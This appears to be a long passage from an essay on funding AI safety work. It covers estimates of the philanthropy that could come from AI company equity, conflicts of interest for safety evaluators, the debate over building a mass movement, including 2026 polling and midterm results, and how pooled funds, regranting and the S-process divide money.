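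If these donors gave away a tenth of the total each year, they would give $37 billion. Ransohoff's higher figure of about $100 billion a year assumes that both companies double in value and that donors give 15 per cent. Alexander Berger of Coefficient has suggested about $40 billion a year, but as TNW noted, his estimate essentially reuses Ransohoff's model.

Prices have changed a lot since May. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 in November, and they fell to $73.85 within a week, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Following SpaceX's Path. Should Investors Be Concerned?* (2026). They closed at $121.04 on 3 December, according to UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*. OpenAI has postponed its own listing until the first half of 2027. *Anthropic Aktie*, a German market report that cites the Financial Times, says weak demand forced OpenAI to lower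 the valuation it sought from investors to $1.25 trillion, from at least $1.4 trillion. The lower figure is still nearly 50% above OpenAI's valuation in May.

The table updates Ransohoff's estimates using the 3 December share price and the lower OpenAI valuation. The Anthropic rows start from figures in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes 2026), and the OpenAI row assumes that the foundation still owns 26 per cent.

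| Source of money | Ransohoff, May 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $220B | $325B |
| Anthropic's founders | $90B | $163B |
| Anthropic's employees, with company matching | $60B | $97B |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | did not exist | $102B |
| Total | $370B | $687B |
| A tenth of the total, per year | $37B | $69B |

The total has nearly doubled, partly because Anthropic created a new fund in October and gave it 5 per cent of its shares, but it could easily fall again. The founders' pledge was worth about $21 billion in January, based on the fortunes listed in *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026). *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based that figure on the last private share price in October. The pledge was worth about $100 billion at its low point in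 November and $163 billion eight days later.

Charities can't spend most of this yet. Anthropic's filing describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders may also have to wait up to a year to sell their shares, as Canelakes explains, and many employees can't sell or give away most of theirs until next spring. According to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*, the Public Benefit Fund is a company Anthropic owns outright, so unlike a foundation, it has no minimum yearly payout and doesn't have to publish tax returns.

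Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, doubted that donors would give a tenth each year. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a debate with Berger, he said that even wealthy people have tended to give only 1 or 1.5 per cent a year. At 1.5 per cent, the December total would produce about $10 billion a year instead of $69 billion. Reich added that the estimate could also be too low, because people who expect AI to transform the world within ten years have a reason to give quickly. Even 5 per cent of the $10 billion would provide AI safety with about $500 million a year, more than the main funders gave in 2025.

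Much of the older money depends on AI as well. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit last year to avoid profiting from it personally. Jaan Tallinn of the Survival and Flourishing Fund led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt, who backs another funder, Schmidt Sciences, took part in it. If they kept their shares, a crash in AI stocks would hit several of the field's main funders at once. Jeff Kaufman told Transformer that a crash should not lead to demands for repayment like those after FTX, because Anthropic's staff came by their shares legitimately.

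### Paying the people who judge you

AI companies' staff may soon be funding the groups that evaluate those companies. Anthropic's safety policy recommends that AI companies commission independent reviews of their safety claims, and requires that these reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy, has said that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits best placed to do these reviews.

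A reviewer in that position can lose some independence without taking orders. It might study a danger that a company is happy to discuss and put off studying a more embarrassing one. Even if the company has no influence on its work, outsiders may not believe its results. David Sacks, who used to advise the White House on AI, told Anthropic's chief executive to "stop pretending METR is independent", according to Protos.

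Transformer compared several groups' rules in March 2026. The table includes its own publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism.

| Group | Money from AI companies | Money from the companies' staff |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses it | Refuses executives and anyone it works with directly on major risk decisions |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Refuses it from frontier developers | Does not currently accept it |
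| Epoch AI | Accepts it | No rule reported |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI, MIRI | No rule reported | No published policy |

METR says that its practice is usually stricter than its rule and that it has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. But it accepts a lot of free use of the companies' models, which it needs for its tests. A company could threaten to withdraw that access, and no number of small donors could replace it.

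Rules about direct gifts also don't cover indirect ones. An Anthropic engineer whose cheque METR would refuse can give the money to a pooled fund, which can then make a grant to METR. Refusing a donor's money can also affect other groups. Habryka claimed in 2024 that METR and a related group had mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's money because of conflicts of interest. They took a large share of what other donors had to give, which left everybody else more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

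The writer Kevin Bass has alleged that METR now ultimately relies on Moskovitz's fortune, including his Anthropic shares, and that this helps to explain its favourable reviews of Anthropic's safety. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats the allegation without having checked it. Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in his foundation and brought him no personal benefit. Berger added that none of the shares had gone to Coefficient. Forbes estimated the holding at up to 0.8 per cent of Anthropic, a stake worth more than $7 billion at the company's May valuation. A review that cut that valuation by 10 per cent would have cost the foundation up to about $770 million. The foundation therefore has a financial interest in what METR finds, but that isn't evidence that METR softened a finding.

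PauseAI US complains that it gets no money from Coefficient. Its executive director, Holly Elmore, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient might have other reasons, such as doubting that a pause is achievable or that protests help. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Two facts about Moskovitz don't fit the accusation well. He gave money to MIRI, which also wants to stop the race to superintelligence, and he worries that AI is advancing too quickly for society to control, as Jacobine (2026) quotes from the New York Times in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. But Karnofsky has close ties to both Coefficient and Anthropic, so the suspicion is understandable.

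### What it would take to replace a large grant

A research group would need 25,000 donors to replace a $5 million grant with gifts of $200, more than the number of people who gave GiveWell less than $1,000 in 2025. Replacing all of Coefficient's 2025 commitments to AI safety would take about 1.8 million such donors, and replacing what it expects to commit in 2026 would take more than five million.

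Finding donors also costs money. AI safety groups don't seem to publish what they spend to recruit each donor, but the advertisements described earlier give a rough idea. At 10 cents a click, a group that gains one donor from every 1,000 clicks pays $100 per donor. If it needs 2,000 clicks, it pays $200, and the donor's first gift only covers the advertising. The table also assumes that 40 per cent of donors, an invented figure, stop giving each year and that the group replaces them.

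| Cost of finding one donor | Finding the first 25,000 | Replacing 10,000 a year | Donors needed to clear $5M a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $1.25M | $0.5M | 28,000 |
| $100 | $2.5M | $1M | 31,000 |
| $200 | $5M | $2M | 42,000 |

Even at $200 per donor, the campaign would eventually pay for itself, but it would raise nothing after costs in the first year. A small research group could hardly afford that without help from a large funder. Such help is plausible, since Coefficient Giving has occasionally matched other donors' gifts to encourage its grantees to find more donors.

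Small donations could fund a small campaign group much more easily. PauseAI UK could cover a year's costs with 500 gifts of £200. Campaign groups are also the most likely to upset donors who own AI shares, so they have the most to gain from finding other donors. And a group doesn't need to replace a large grant in full. If small donors paid for its core staff, it could survive losing the grant by cancelling some projects.

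### Small donors have opinions too

Even a charity that can ignore any one of its 25,000 donors can't ignore what most of them believe. People who give because they are frightened of AI may leave if the charity reports that a danger is smaller than it had thought. The group in the example would lose $2.5 million if half its donors left. The Singularity Institute's board feared a similar reaction when it reported its loss in 2009, though a specialist funder might have read the whole explanation.

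Small donors can share blind spots with large ones. Most people who now give to AI safety read the same few websites, and some work at AI companies. A broader public would bring different opinions, but would probably have less patience with a research group that spends three years on a theory and finds that it doesn't work.

Midsize donors might offer a better balance. KSL quotes Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a wild animal charity, as saying that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. Shorb expects midsize donors to play an outsize role. A hundred people giving $50,000 each would also replace a $5 million grant, and a charity's director could phone all of them in a week.

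### Governments and several large funders

Public money would reduce the field's dependence on AI fortunes, and governments have far more money than philanthropists. In the Asterisk debate, Reich argued that philanthropists should pay for long experiments and then ask governments to take over the ones that work. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, but Berger told Smith that the institutes have struggled to keep their staff. When AI agents hacked the software site Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI called in Redwood Research, which relies on philanthropy, as one of two main groups to analyse the breach.

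Governments can also withdraw funding. Berger mentioned that the American cuts to foreign aid in 2025 were roughly $40 billion a year, 250 times what the FTX Future Fund had committed. And a government that wants its own AI companies to win may dislike bad news about them at least as much as their shareholders do.

Raising money from several large funders is much quicker than recruiting donors from the public. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced commitments equal to more than 150,000 gifts of $200. FAR.AI, a technical safety group, planned to use the money to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, and said having several funders would help it stay independent.

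It named five main supporters, which have ties to one another or to AI companies. Coefficient has given money to another of the five, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, backs the AI Safety Fund. The founders of the other two, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, invested in Anthropic in 2021.

Coefficient's offer to advise new donors raises a similar problem. It was already helping more than 20 people who give large amounts to AI safety. If they all follow its recommendations, a charity may have 20 donors and still depend on Coefficient's judgement.

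## Does field-building need a mass movement?

A few large funders can keep a research group open, but they account for very few votes. Some people therefore think AI safety needs a large public following even if it never needs donations from the public. Others think a mass movement would do harm regardless of who funded it.

### The case for a movement

For years, people who worried about AI mostly took their concerns to officials and companies in private. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits this approach with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the UK's AI Security Institute and parts of the European Union's AI Act. But the Trump administration rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law. A government can drop a rule without much backlash if hardly any voters know it exists.

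AI companies can lobby in private too, and they have far more money. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from April 2026, quotes Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First, who thinks AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with groups that have power of their own. Those groups mostly worry about other things. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group.

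Supporters of a movement would therefore start with concerns about jobs, surveillance and children. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, cares mainly about extinction but thinks advocates have to approach the subject by "side roads". He wants them to seek out parents worried about chatbots and neighbours worried about data centres. McCoy sees these complaints as symptoms of one problem, that a few investors and executives are gaining enormous power and answer to nobody.

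Someone could campaign for years to protect jobs from AI and never take an interest in the larger risk of losing control of it. As one reader of the article objected, loss of control means that a system acts against its overseers, which is not just a more severe kind of unemployment.

### The case against

The LessWrong post *Should AI safety be a mass movement?* leans towards talking to officials and experts instead, for three main reasons. The public has trouble caring about a risk that seems remote and strange, and may not start to care until the harm is severe. If political parties take opposite sides on AI safety, it becomes hard to work with the one that opposes it. Lobbying officials is also quicker than changing millions of minds, which matters if dangerous AI is close.

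The author points out that governments already guard against asteroids and biological weapons without popular demand. Those are easier cases, though, because no industry makes money from asteroids. The author also concedes that climate activism has done well with a danger mostly in the future, and that AI had already become a political issue without much help from safety advocates.

Anton Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, from September 2025, focuses more on the problems with a movement's demands. People join movements for specific demands and may feel betrayed when leaders change them, but the right demands on AI keep changing. Leicht's example is a movement to halt AI at the level of GPT-4, a 2023 model. Two years later, it would have been stuck with an unworkable demand. A road safety campaign can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can see whether fewer people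 die. A movement against extinction has no such measure of progress, so Leicht expects it to drift towards opposing whatever its members already dislike, such as large corporations.

Leicht also thinks an organised movement would make real public support less convincing. To a politician, 5,000 protesters matter as a sign that many other voters feel the same way, and they are a poor sign if a foundation paid to assemble them.

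As a hypothetical example, suppose a senator thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that voters broadly share a worry. If they do, a crowd of 5,000 will turn up on its own 60 per cent of the time, and if they don't, 20 per cent of the time. Seeing the crowd should raise the senator's estimate from 50 to 75 per cent. If a rich donor would have produced the same crowd whether or not voters shared the worry, the estimate should stay at 50 per cent.

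Finally, Leicht fears that opponents will blame respectable policy groups for a movement's worst moments. Research on protest suggests that radicals can help moderates, but Leicht thinks this works only when the public can tell them apart, which is hard when both get money from the same funders. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, is more hopeful. She told Transformer that Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads, was unpopular but drew so much attention to home insulation that moderate groups went on to win policy changes.

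Leicht would prefer several narrow groups, each speaking for people with a particular stake in AI. He cites Encode as a good example, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual images of children.

### Winning experts or repelling them

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, was concerned with the effect on the field. During an online debate about pausing AI, he described two ways AI safety could develop. In one, safety researchers know more than anyone else about the newest systems, and the best young engineers come to them for the interesting conversations. When the public eventually demands regulation, the field has plenty of competent people to make it work.

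In the other scenario, AI safety comes to resemble environmentalism. It reaches more people but drives away many of the experts it needs. Ngo said someone had told a friend of his, a machine-learning researcher, that they were "worse than Hitler". He thought activists might also oppose useful research, much as some environmentalists oppose nuclear power, and that the resulting laws would be grandly symbolic and full of loopholes.

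Ngo admitted that both pictures were caricatures. One person replied that the same exercise could easily favour activism. In that version, the friendly experts make progress too slowly to prevent a disaster, while the environmentalists build a broad coalition, pass national laws and move hundreds of billions of dollars into clean technology. Ngo wanted people campaigning for a pause to think about how they affect the culture of the field, not to stop campaigning. That seems a reasonable request whichever picture is closer to the truth.

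### The vote on state laws

The first good test came in July 2025, when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a large budget bill. Days earlier, Senator Marsha Blackburn had agreed to a compromise that would have exempted rules on child safety and the use of artists' likenesses. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* reports that LawAI, a legal research group, found that the wording might not protect those rules. Advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders, while Steve Bannon and another prominent conservative reportedly phoned Blackburn's office. Blackburn then withdrew from the deal.

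So specialists found the flaw, and people with a large following made it politically risky to ignore. Leicht treats the vote as a success for public feeling that nobody had organised. Transformer credits safety groups with helping to build the coalition, but calls the vote a victory for opponents of big technology companies more than for AI safety. Blackburn was content to give up state laws on extreme risks as long as she could keep the ones on children. The episode supports both the idea that safety groups can win by joining larger causes and the fear that their allies will trade away the safety groups' priorities.

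The victory lasted only until December 2025, when President Trump signed an order against state AI laws. Schneier notes in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that more than 70 per cent of likely voters had wanted state and federal regulators involved in AI. Evidently, broad support in polls doesn't stop a president from opposing regulation if he expects few people to change their vote over it.

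### The parties change places

The party split that the LessWrong author feared has partly happened. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) gives the share of Americans in each party who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

| Year | Republicans | Democrats | More concerned party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | Republicans, by 14 points |
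| 2023 | 59% | 46% | Republicans, by 13 |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | Republicans, by 9 |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | Democrats, by 1 |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | Democrats, by 7 |

The gap between the parties has reversed since 2021 and in 2026 is half as wide. Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45 per cent in 2023 to 63 per cent in 2026, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Concern among moderates in both parties barely changed. This looks more like people following their party than judging AI for themselves.

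Democrats and Republicans differ more on other questions. In a September poll, 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). But Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that majorities of both parties thought AI was developing too quickly, with 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans saying so. Similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. When asked which party would handle AI better, 39 per cent trusted neither, and those who chose a party were almost evenly divided.

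This split is hard to blame on a mass movement for AI safety, because there wasn't one. The San Francisco protest that Transformer covered in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. When *ai safety needs a different kind of movement* appeared on an effective altruist forum, a little over 1,000 people had pledged to join MIRI's march on Washington, about 1 per cent of the 100,000 it requires.

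A more likely cause of the partisan split over AI is that Trump sided with the industry and Democrats saw an opportunity. As late as November 2025, *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) described worries about AI as not tied to either party. If politicians will split over AI anyway, keeping quiet doesn't protect the field much. A large movement might still have made the split worse, particularly if it recruited only on the left.

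### What voters rejected in November

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections. Voters also approved 40 of 41 local and state measures to limit data centres, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that hard-line opponents of data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

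These results are good evidence that the public can move quickly and beat a rich industry. Democrats had taken up the issue only about a year before. The British campaign against the slave trade, which PauseAI UK's leader offers as a hopeful model, took 20 years to get its first big law. But the 40 victories were not independent tests of this. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* points out that 21 of them were in Ohio and that some measures only changed zoning or approval rules.

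Opposition to data centres is also weak evidence of concern about catastrophe. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, researchers asked people to explain their opposition in their own words. Twenty-eight per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed broad distrust of AI or its makers, and some of those may not have had extinction in mind.

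Opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democrats, even after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and background. That doesn't show that the issue won votes, because people may adopt the opinions of a candidate they already like. Democrats might also have won without AI as an issue. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, describes an NBC exit poll in which 23 per cent of voters called data centres crucial to their choice for Congress, but the economy, fuel costs, corruption and the state of democracy all ranked higher. *Big Tech goes down with GOP*, by McHugh, Sutton and colleagues, quotes a Republican consultant who put the war with Iran and its effects at home among the top factors.

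The campaign money is even harder to interpret. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, which wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won (59 per cent). Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won (85 per cent). The industry's side had the better record, but it backed many candidates in safe seats. Both groups largely stayed out of the general election in most races.

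The AI industry may gain little from some of the winning candidates it backed. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state rules that its funders oppose. Supporters of a mass movement would predict roughly this, since a politician can take a donor's money and still fear voters more than the donor.

### Did the public ask for the wrong laws?

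In spring 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national ban on new data centres. It would last until Congress passed laws to make AI "safe and effective", share its profits and stop it from raising electricity prices. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* criticises the bill for not defining "safe" and having no plan for an international treaty. Sanders talked at length about extinction when he announced the bill, but Ocasio-Cortez used "existential" to describe problems like deepfakes and electricity costs.

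This is close to what Leicht predicted. But the bill had almost no chance of becoming law, so it is better evidence of the coalition's priorities than of the laws it would pass. A ban might also reduce the risk by accident, since leading AI companies are short of computing power, or it might just move construction abroad. Transformer concluded that joining the populists may still be the only way to draw attention to existential risk.

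In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia attacked technology executives for building bunkers while they warn that their own AI could cause human extinction. This was a sentence in a speech, not a policy, but few senators in 2023 would have expected it to win votes.

Public mobilisation played a smaller part in the laws that deal most directly with extreme risks. California's governor vetoed Scott Wiener's first bill in 2024 and signed a narrower one the next year. In New York, the legislature passed Alex Bores's RAISE Act, but Transformer reported in December 2025 that the governor had gutted it. Determined legislators and small expert groups seem to have led the effort in both states, with favourable polls but no mass movement behind them. So specialists can get laws passed, but they had less success in stopping governors from weakening them. Nobody can say whether a larger public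 following would have changed that.

Passing laws in Congress will be harder. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* expects hearings and subpoenas from early 2027, but most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. It gives the best odds to bipartisan measures, such as children's online safety and controls on chip exports. A movement that wins over only Democrats could fill committee hearings and still fail to pass a law. It could block a law more easily, and the article describes Congress as now much less likely to override the states.

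### Laboratories and legislatures

Considering research and regulation separately resolves much of the disagreement. For example, a laboratory that wants to test whether a new method can catch an AI system deceiving its users needs a system to test, computers, a few years' funding and perhaps a dozen able people. More public support would not change the experiment's result, and an angry campaign might make it harder to hire those people.

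A law requiring every AI company to use the method is a different matter, because companies have a reason to fight it and the legislators who vote on it want to be re-elected. Someone can therefore consistently believe that AI safety research should stay small and expert while AI regulation needs millions of supporters. The LessWrong author makes a similar concession, that some groups may be better suited to persuading the public than to lobbying officials.

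Field-building and mass movements still affect each other. Governments pay for some research, and voters could press them to pay for more. Outside researchers depend on companies for access to the newest systems, and a law could guarantee that access. Legislators need experts to check the details of bills, as the dispute over Blackburn's compromise showed. And if the public thinks of researchers and protesters as one group, a researcher can lose a job or a chance to be heard because of a protester's mistake.

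### Money, names and votes

A mass movement mainly needs people to do things that are free, such as voting, signing petitions and phoning politicians. Supporters of AI safety could do all of these without donating, so asking them for money is worthwhile only if donations add something more.

Signatures are cheap to collect. Build American AI, an industry-backed campaign, advertises a list of more than 500,000 supporters. Transformer reported in March 2026 that the campaign had spent at least $500,000 on advertisements to get them, or about $1 a name. A politician who learns this has little reason to fear the list. Someone who gives $20 has shown at least a little more commitment than someone who only signs a list, and is probably more likely to turn up when it matters, though no AI safety group seems to have measured this.

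Donations also pay for staff, and a campaign needs staff to find out when a committee will vote and tell the right supporters in time. A list of members helps, whether or not they have paid, but it has to be long because legislators mostly care about their own districts. If members were spread evenly over the 435 districts of the House of Representatives, a list of 1,000 would include two or three per district, while a list of 100,000 would include about 230, enough to fill a town hall meeting.

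Small gifts would help most by countering the suspicion that somebody else is behind the campaign. Public First Action, part of the Public First network, has received half of its $80 million from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. That lets critics describe the argument over AI as a fight between two sets of technology companies. It also loses the group allies on the left, some of whom resent its help for Representative Valerie Foushee against a progressive challenger in North Carolina. Small donors could hardly replace Anthropic's $40 million, but they could support a protest group as cheap to run as PauseAI UK. Leicht's complaint about paid-for movements would then be much weaker, and research groups with other funders could more credibly deny any connection to the protesters.

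Donors don't represent the electorate well. They tend to have more money and stronger opinions than other people, and many live in uncompetitive districts. A group that counted only donors as members would leave out people whose votes count just as much, such as a warehouse worker who expects to lose her job to a machine but can't spare $20.

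## Can public money be joined to specialist judgement?

Someone with $20 to spare can't investigate research groups but can give the money to someone who does. AI safety already has several arrangements for this. Donors who use them don't have to judge projects themselves, but they still have to decide whose judgement to trust.

### Pooled funds

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a pooled fund that made grants of roughly $5,000 to $200,000, mostly to individuals and new projects. It paid out about $6 million in its busier years. Its average grant was about $43,000, too small for many institutional funders.

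The managers mostly worked part-time. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the post announcing the fund's closure, says they spent most of their time on the kind of work they wanted to fund, such as research or running organisations. The manager who wrote it thinks full-time grantmakers rarely understand a field deeply enough to back a good idea that is out of fashion.

The fund was worse at telling donors what it had done. Its last report covered grants up to March 2024, so people who gave in 2025 had little recent information beyond a database of grants.

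In April 2026 the fund was looking for new leaders, and four months later it announced that it would close. One reason was that the managers had other work they thought more valuable. Another was friction with the fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism. Some of the grants that most excited the manager who wrote the announcement, including grants to individuals, companies and projects close to politics, carried legal or reputational risks for the centre. Over time, this manager had begun to consider only grants the centre could comfortably handle, and donors would have had no way of knowing this.

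The managers decided not to pass the name on to a new team because they thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. That was honest but awkward for donors, who by the earlier calculation need a record of about 145 grants to tell a good fund from a mediocre one with much confidence. The people who made those grants may leave before donors can use what they have learned.

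The LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, is starting with $1 million. That would pay for 23 grants of the LTFF's average size, while 145 such grants would cost more than $6 million. In *Transformative AI Fund*, Giving What We Can lists the new fund but warns that it has not yet evaluated it.

The new fund also rejects the LTFF's theory of who should make grants. It has a full-time head because EA Funds credits the recent success of its Animal Welfare Fund to having a full-time leader. EA Funds has promised quarterly reports that explain a selection of grants, with the first due by the end of 2026. Grants that need to stay private will appear only in the totals.

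Small donors can also give to Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund or the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), a spin-off from the LTFF. The ARM Fund promises to spend every donated dollar on grants, apart from payment fees, and raises money for its running costs separately. But by mid-2026 it had not announced any grants on its website.

### Regranting in the open

Regranting means giving money to a person or fund that then chooses the final recipients. Manifund, a funding website founded in 2023, gives individual experts their own budgets. In 2025 each expert had at least $100,000 and could quickly make grants of $5,000 to $50,000. The first ten experts that year included people from Google DeepMind, METR and Longview Philanthropy.

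Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants worth $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000, along with who made each one and why. The other arrangements discussed here publish less for outsiders to read.

Regrantors can take risks that an institution would avoid. As Manifund explains, the regrantor from Longview could support projects that Longview might not want to endorse publicly. He could also make small grants, while Longview rarely considers any below $200,000.

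But regrantors are useful largely because they know people. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* describes them as experts with good track records and wide networks who spend money on behalf of donors less involved in the field. A wide network helps a regrantor find promising projects early, but it also means that some of the money will probably go to friends, with no committee to question those grants. Publishing the reasons for grants helps a little, because a reader who knows that a regrantor and a grantee share an office can point it out.

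Regrantors may also have ties to AI companies. Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors*, a list of people it hoped to give $50,000 each in 2026, includes one who had moved from METR to Anthropic.

Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* argues that a few successes can prove the programme's value, because giving is hits-based. Its example is Timaeus, a research group that started with $143,000 from four regrantors in August 2023. Timaeus later merged with another group, Resolution, and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety grant Coefficient has made.

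This is impressive, but Manifund picked the example after seeing how the grants turned out. A donor can learn very little from it about the other grants, many of which may have achieved nothing. A large grant from Coefficient is evidence that Coefficient thinks highly of Timaeus, but not necessarily that Timaeus has made AI safer.

### How the S-process divides money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes Jaan Tallinn's money through the S-process, short for "simulation process". Several evaluators estimate how much good each project would do with its first dollar and how quickly the benefit of each extra dollar falls as the project gets more money. Software then calculates the grants from these estimates.

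Tallinn and the fund invite the evaluators, who look through the applications and declare any conflicts of interest. Each evaluator then draws a curve for every project they might support, showing the value of each additional dollar. In the 2021 round, they set the value of the first dollar, the point at which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve in between. They vote on which projects to discuss, debate them, and revise their curves until the end of the last meeting. Tallinn draws similar curves for the evaluators, and these determine how much money each one directs.

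The software makes the evaluators take turns. On each turn, $1,000 goes to the project that ranks highest on that evaluator's curves, given what it has already received from everyone.

Suppose Ana and Ben each have $30,000 to allocate, $10,000 at a time. Each of them scores the next $10,000 for a project, and the score falls with every $10,000 the project receives. Ana's score for a laboratory starts at 10 and falls by 3 each time, and her score for a fellowship starts at 8 and falls by 2. Ben's score for the fellowship starts at 9 and falls by 3, and his score for a newsletter starts at 7 and falls by 2. Ana sees no value in the newsletter, and Ben sees none in the laboratory.

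| Turn | Scores at that point | $10,000 goes to |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Laboratory 10, fellowship 8 | Laboratory |
| Ben | Fellowship 9, newsletter 7 | Fellowship |
| Ana | Laboratory 7, fellowship 6 | Laboratory |
| Ben | Newsletter 7, fellowship 6 | Newsletter |
| Ana | Fellowship 6, laboratory 4 | Fellowship |
| Ben | Newsletter 5, fellowship 3 | Newsletter |

Each project ends up with $20,000. Ana and Ben have coordinated without having to agree, because Ben would have given his last $10,000 to the fellowship if Ana had not just done so. If the software had averaged their scores instead, the fellowship would have received $30,000, the laboratory $20,000 and the newsletter $10,000.

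The S-process therefore tends to favour a project that one evaluator loves over one that everybody finds acceptable. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), for example, twelve evaluators on three panels recommended $34.3 million, including $1.6 million for MIRI. Nearly all of MIRI's money came from a panel of three, while the main panel of six recommended only $46,000. Two of those six were MIRI's president, Nate Soares, and its chief executive, Malo Bourgon. Under the 2021 rules, evaluators could not fund a group if they had a conflict of interest. If that rule still applied, it probably explains part of the difference.

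As with small donors acting independently, a harmful project needs only one enthusiastic supporter to be funded. Discussion should reduce that risk, and evaluators can publicly disown a grant, as they did with two grants in 2025.

Evaluators also have little time. According to Zvi, an evaluator in the 2026 round, the fund expected each evaluator to spend about 30 hours considering more than 200 applications. That allows at most about nine minutes per application, even without meetings. Zvi spent longer than that and still felt rushed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund requires evaluators only to skim each eligible application.

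In *SFF is very suboptimal*, another evaluator criticised the long application form and the five-month wait for a decision, but still thought the grants probably did more than half as much good as a better system could have with the same budget.

Small donors don't contribute to these rounds, but they can use the results. In 2025, the fund offered about $9.7 million of its money only as a match for other people's donations. Each charity chose its own matching rate. The Centre for the Governance of AI, for example, chose 25 cents on the dollar, so it would have to raise about $2.8 million elsewhere to collect its full $696,000.

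The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) also shows how much more each organization would have received, based on the evaluators' curves, if the budget had been larger. METR would have received another $220,000 if the budget had been $5 million larger, and another $1.21 million if it had been $15 million larger. The list is free to use, but it doesn't include the evaluators' reasons, and a donor reading it a year later can't tell whether somebody has already filled the gap.

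### Opening the S-process to more funders

Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka launched in 2026, offers the S-process to other funders. They can rank projects, evaluators to follow, or both. If two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. According to the launch announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, the first round was expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million, and further rounds were expected every three months.

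The platform advises funders who don't already trust an evaluator to spend about ten hours reading evaluations and watching the evaluators debate. Funders who want to choose projects themselves should allow about 50 hours. That much time is reasonable for someone giving $100,000 a year, the minimum for joining, but not for someone giving $100. The platform encourages evaluators to share their write-ups with all its funders, but the general public can't read them.

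Evaluators earn 2 per cent of the money they direct. This rewards them for careful work, but it also gives them a reason to recommend spending. An evaluator who persuades a funder to keep $1 million gives up $20,000.

Some small donors have ended up supporting the platform anyway. When the LTFF closed, it had about $3.7 million left, some of it presumably from small gifts. Its managers, who included Habryka, decided to give a quarter of this to the Transformative AI Fund and to spend most of the rest through Lightcone Commons.

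Lightcone waived its usual 5 per cent fee on the LTFF's money to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter approved but thought personal ties were a bigger problem than the fees, since many recipients in such a small field will be friends or former colleagues of the people who give out the money.

### Donor lotteries

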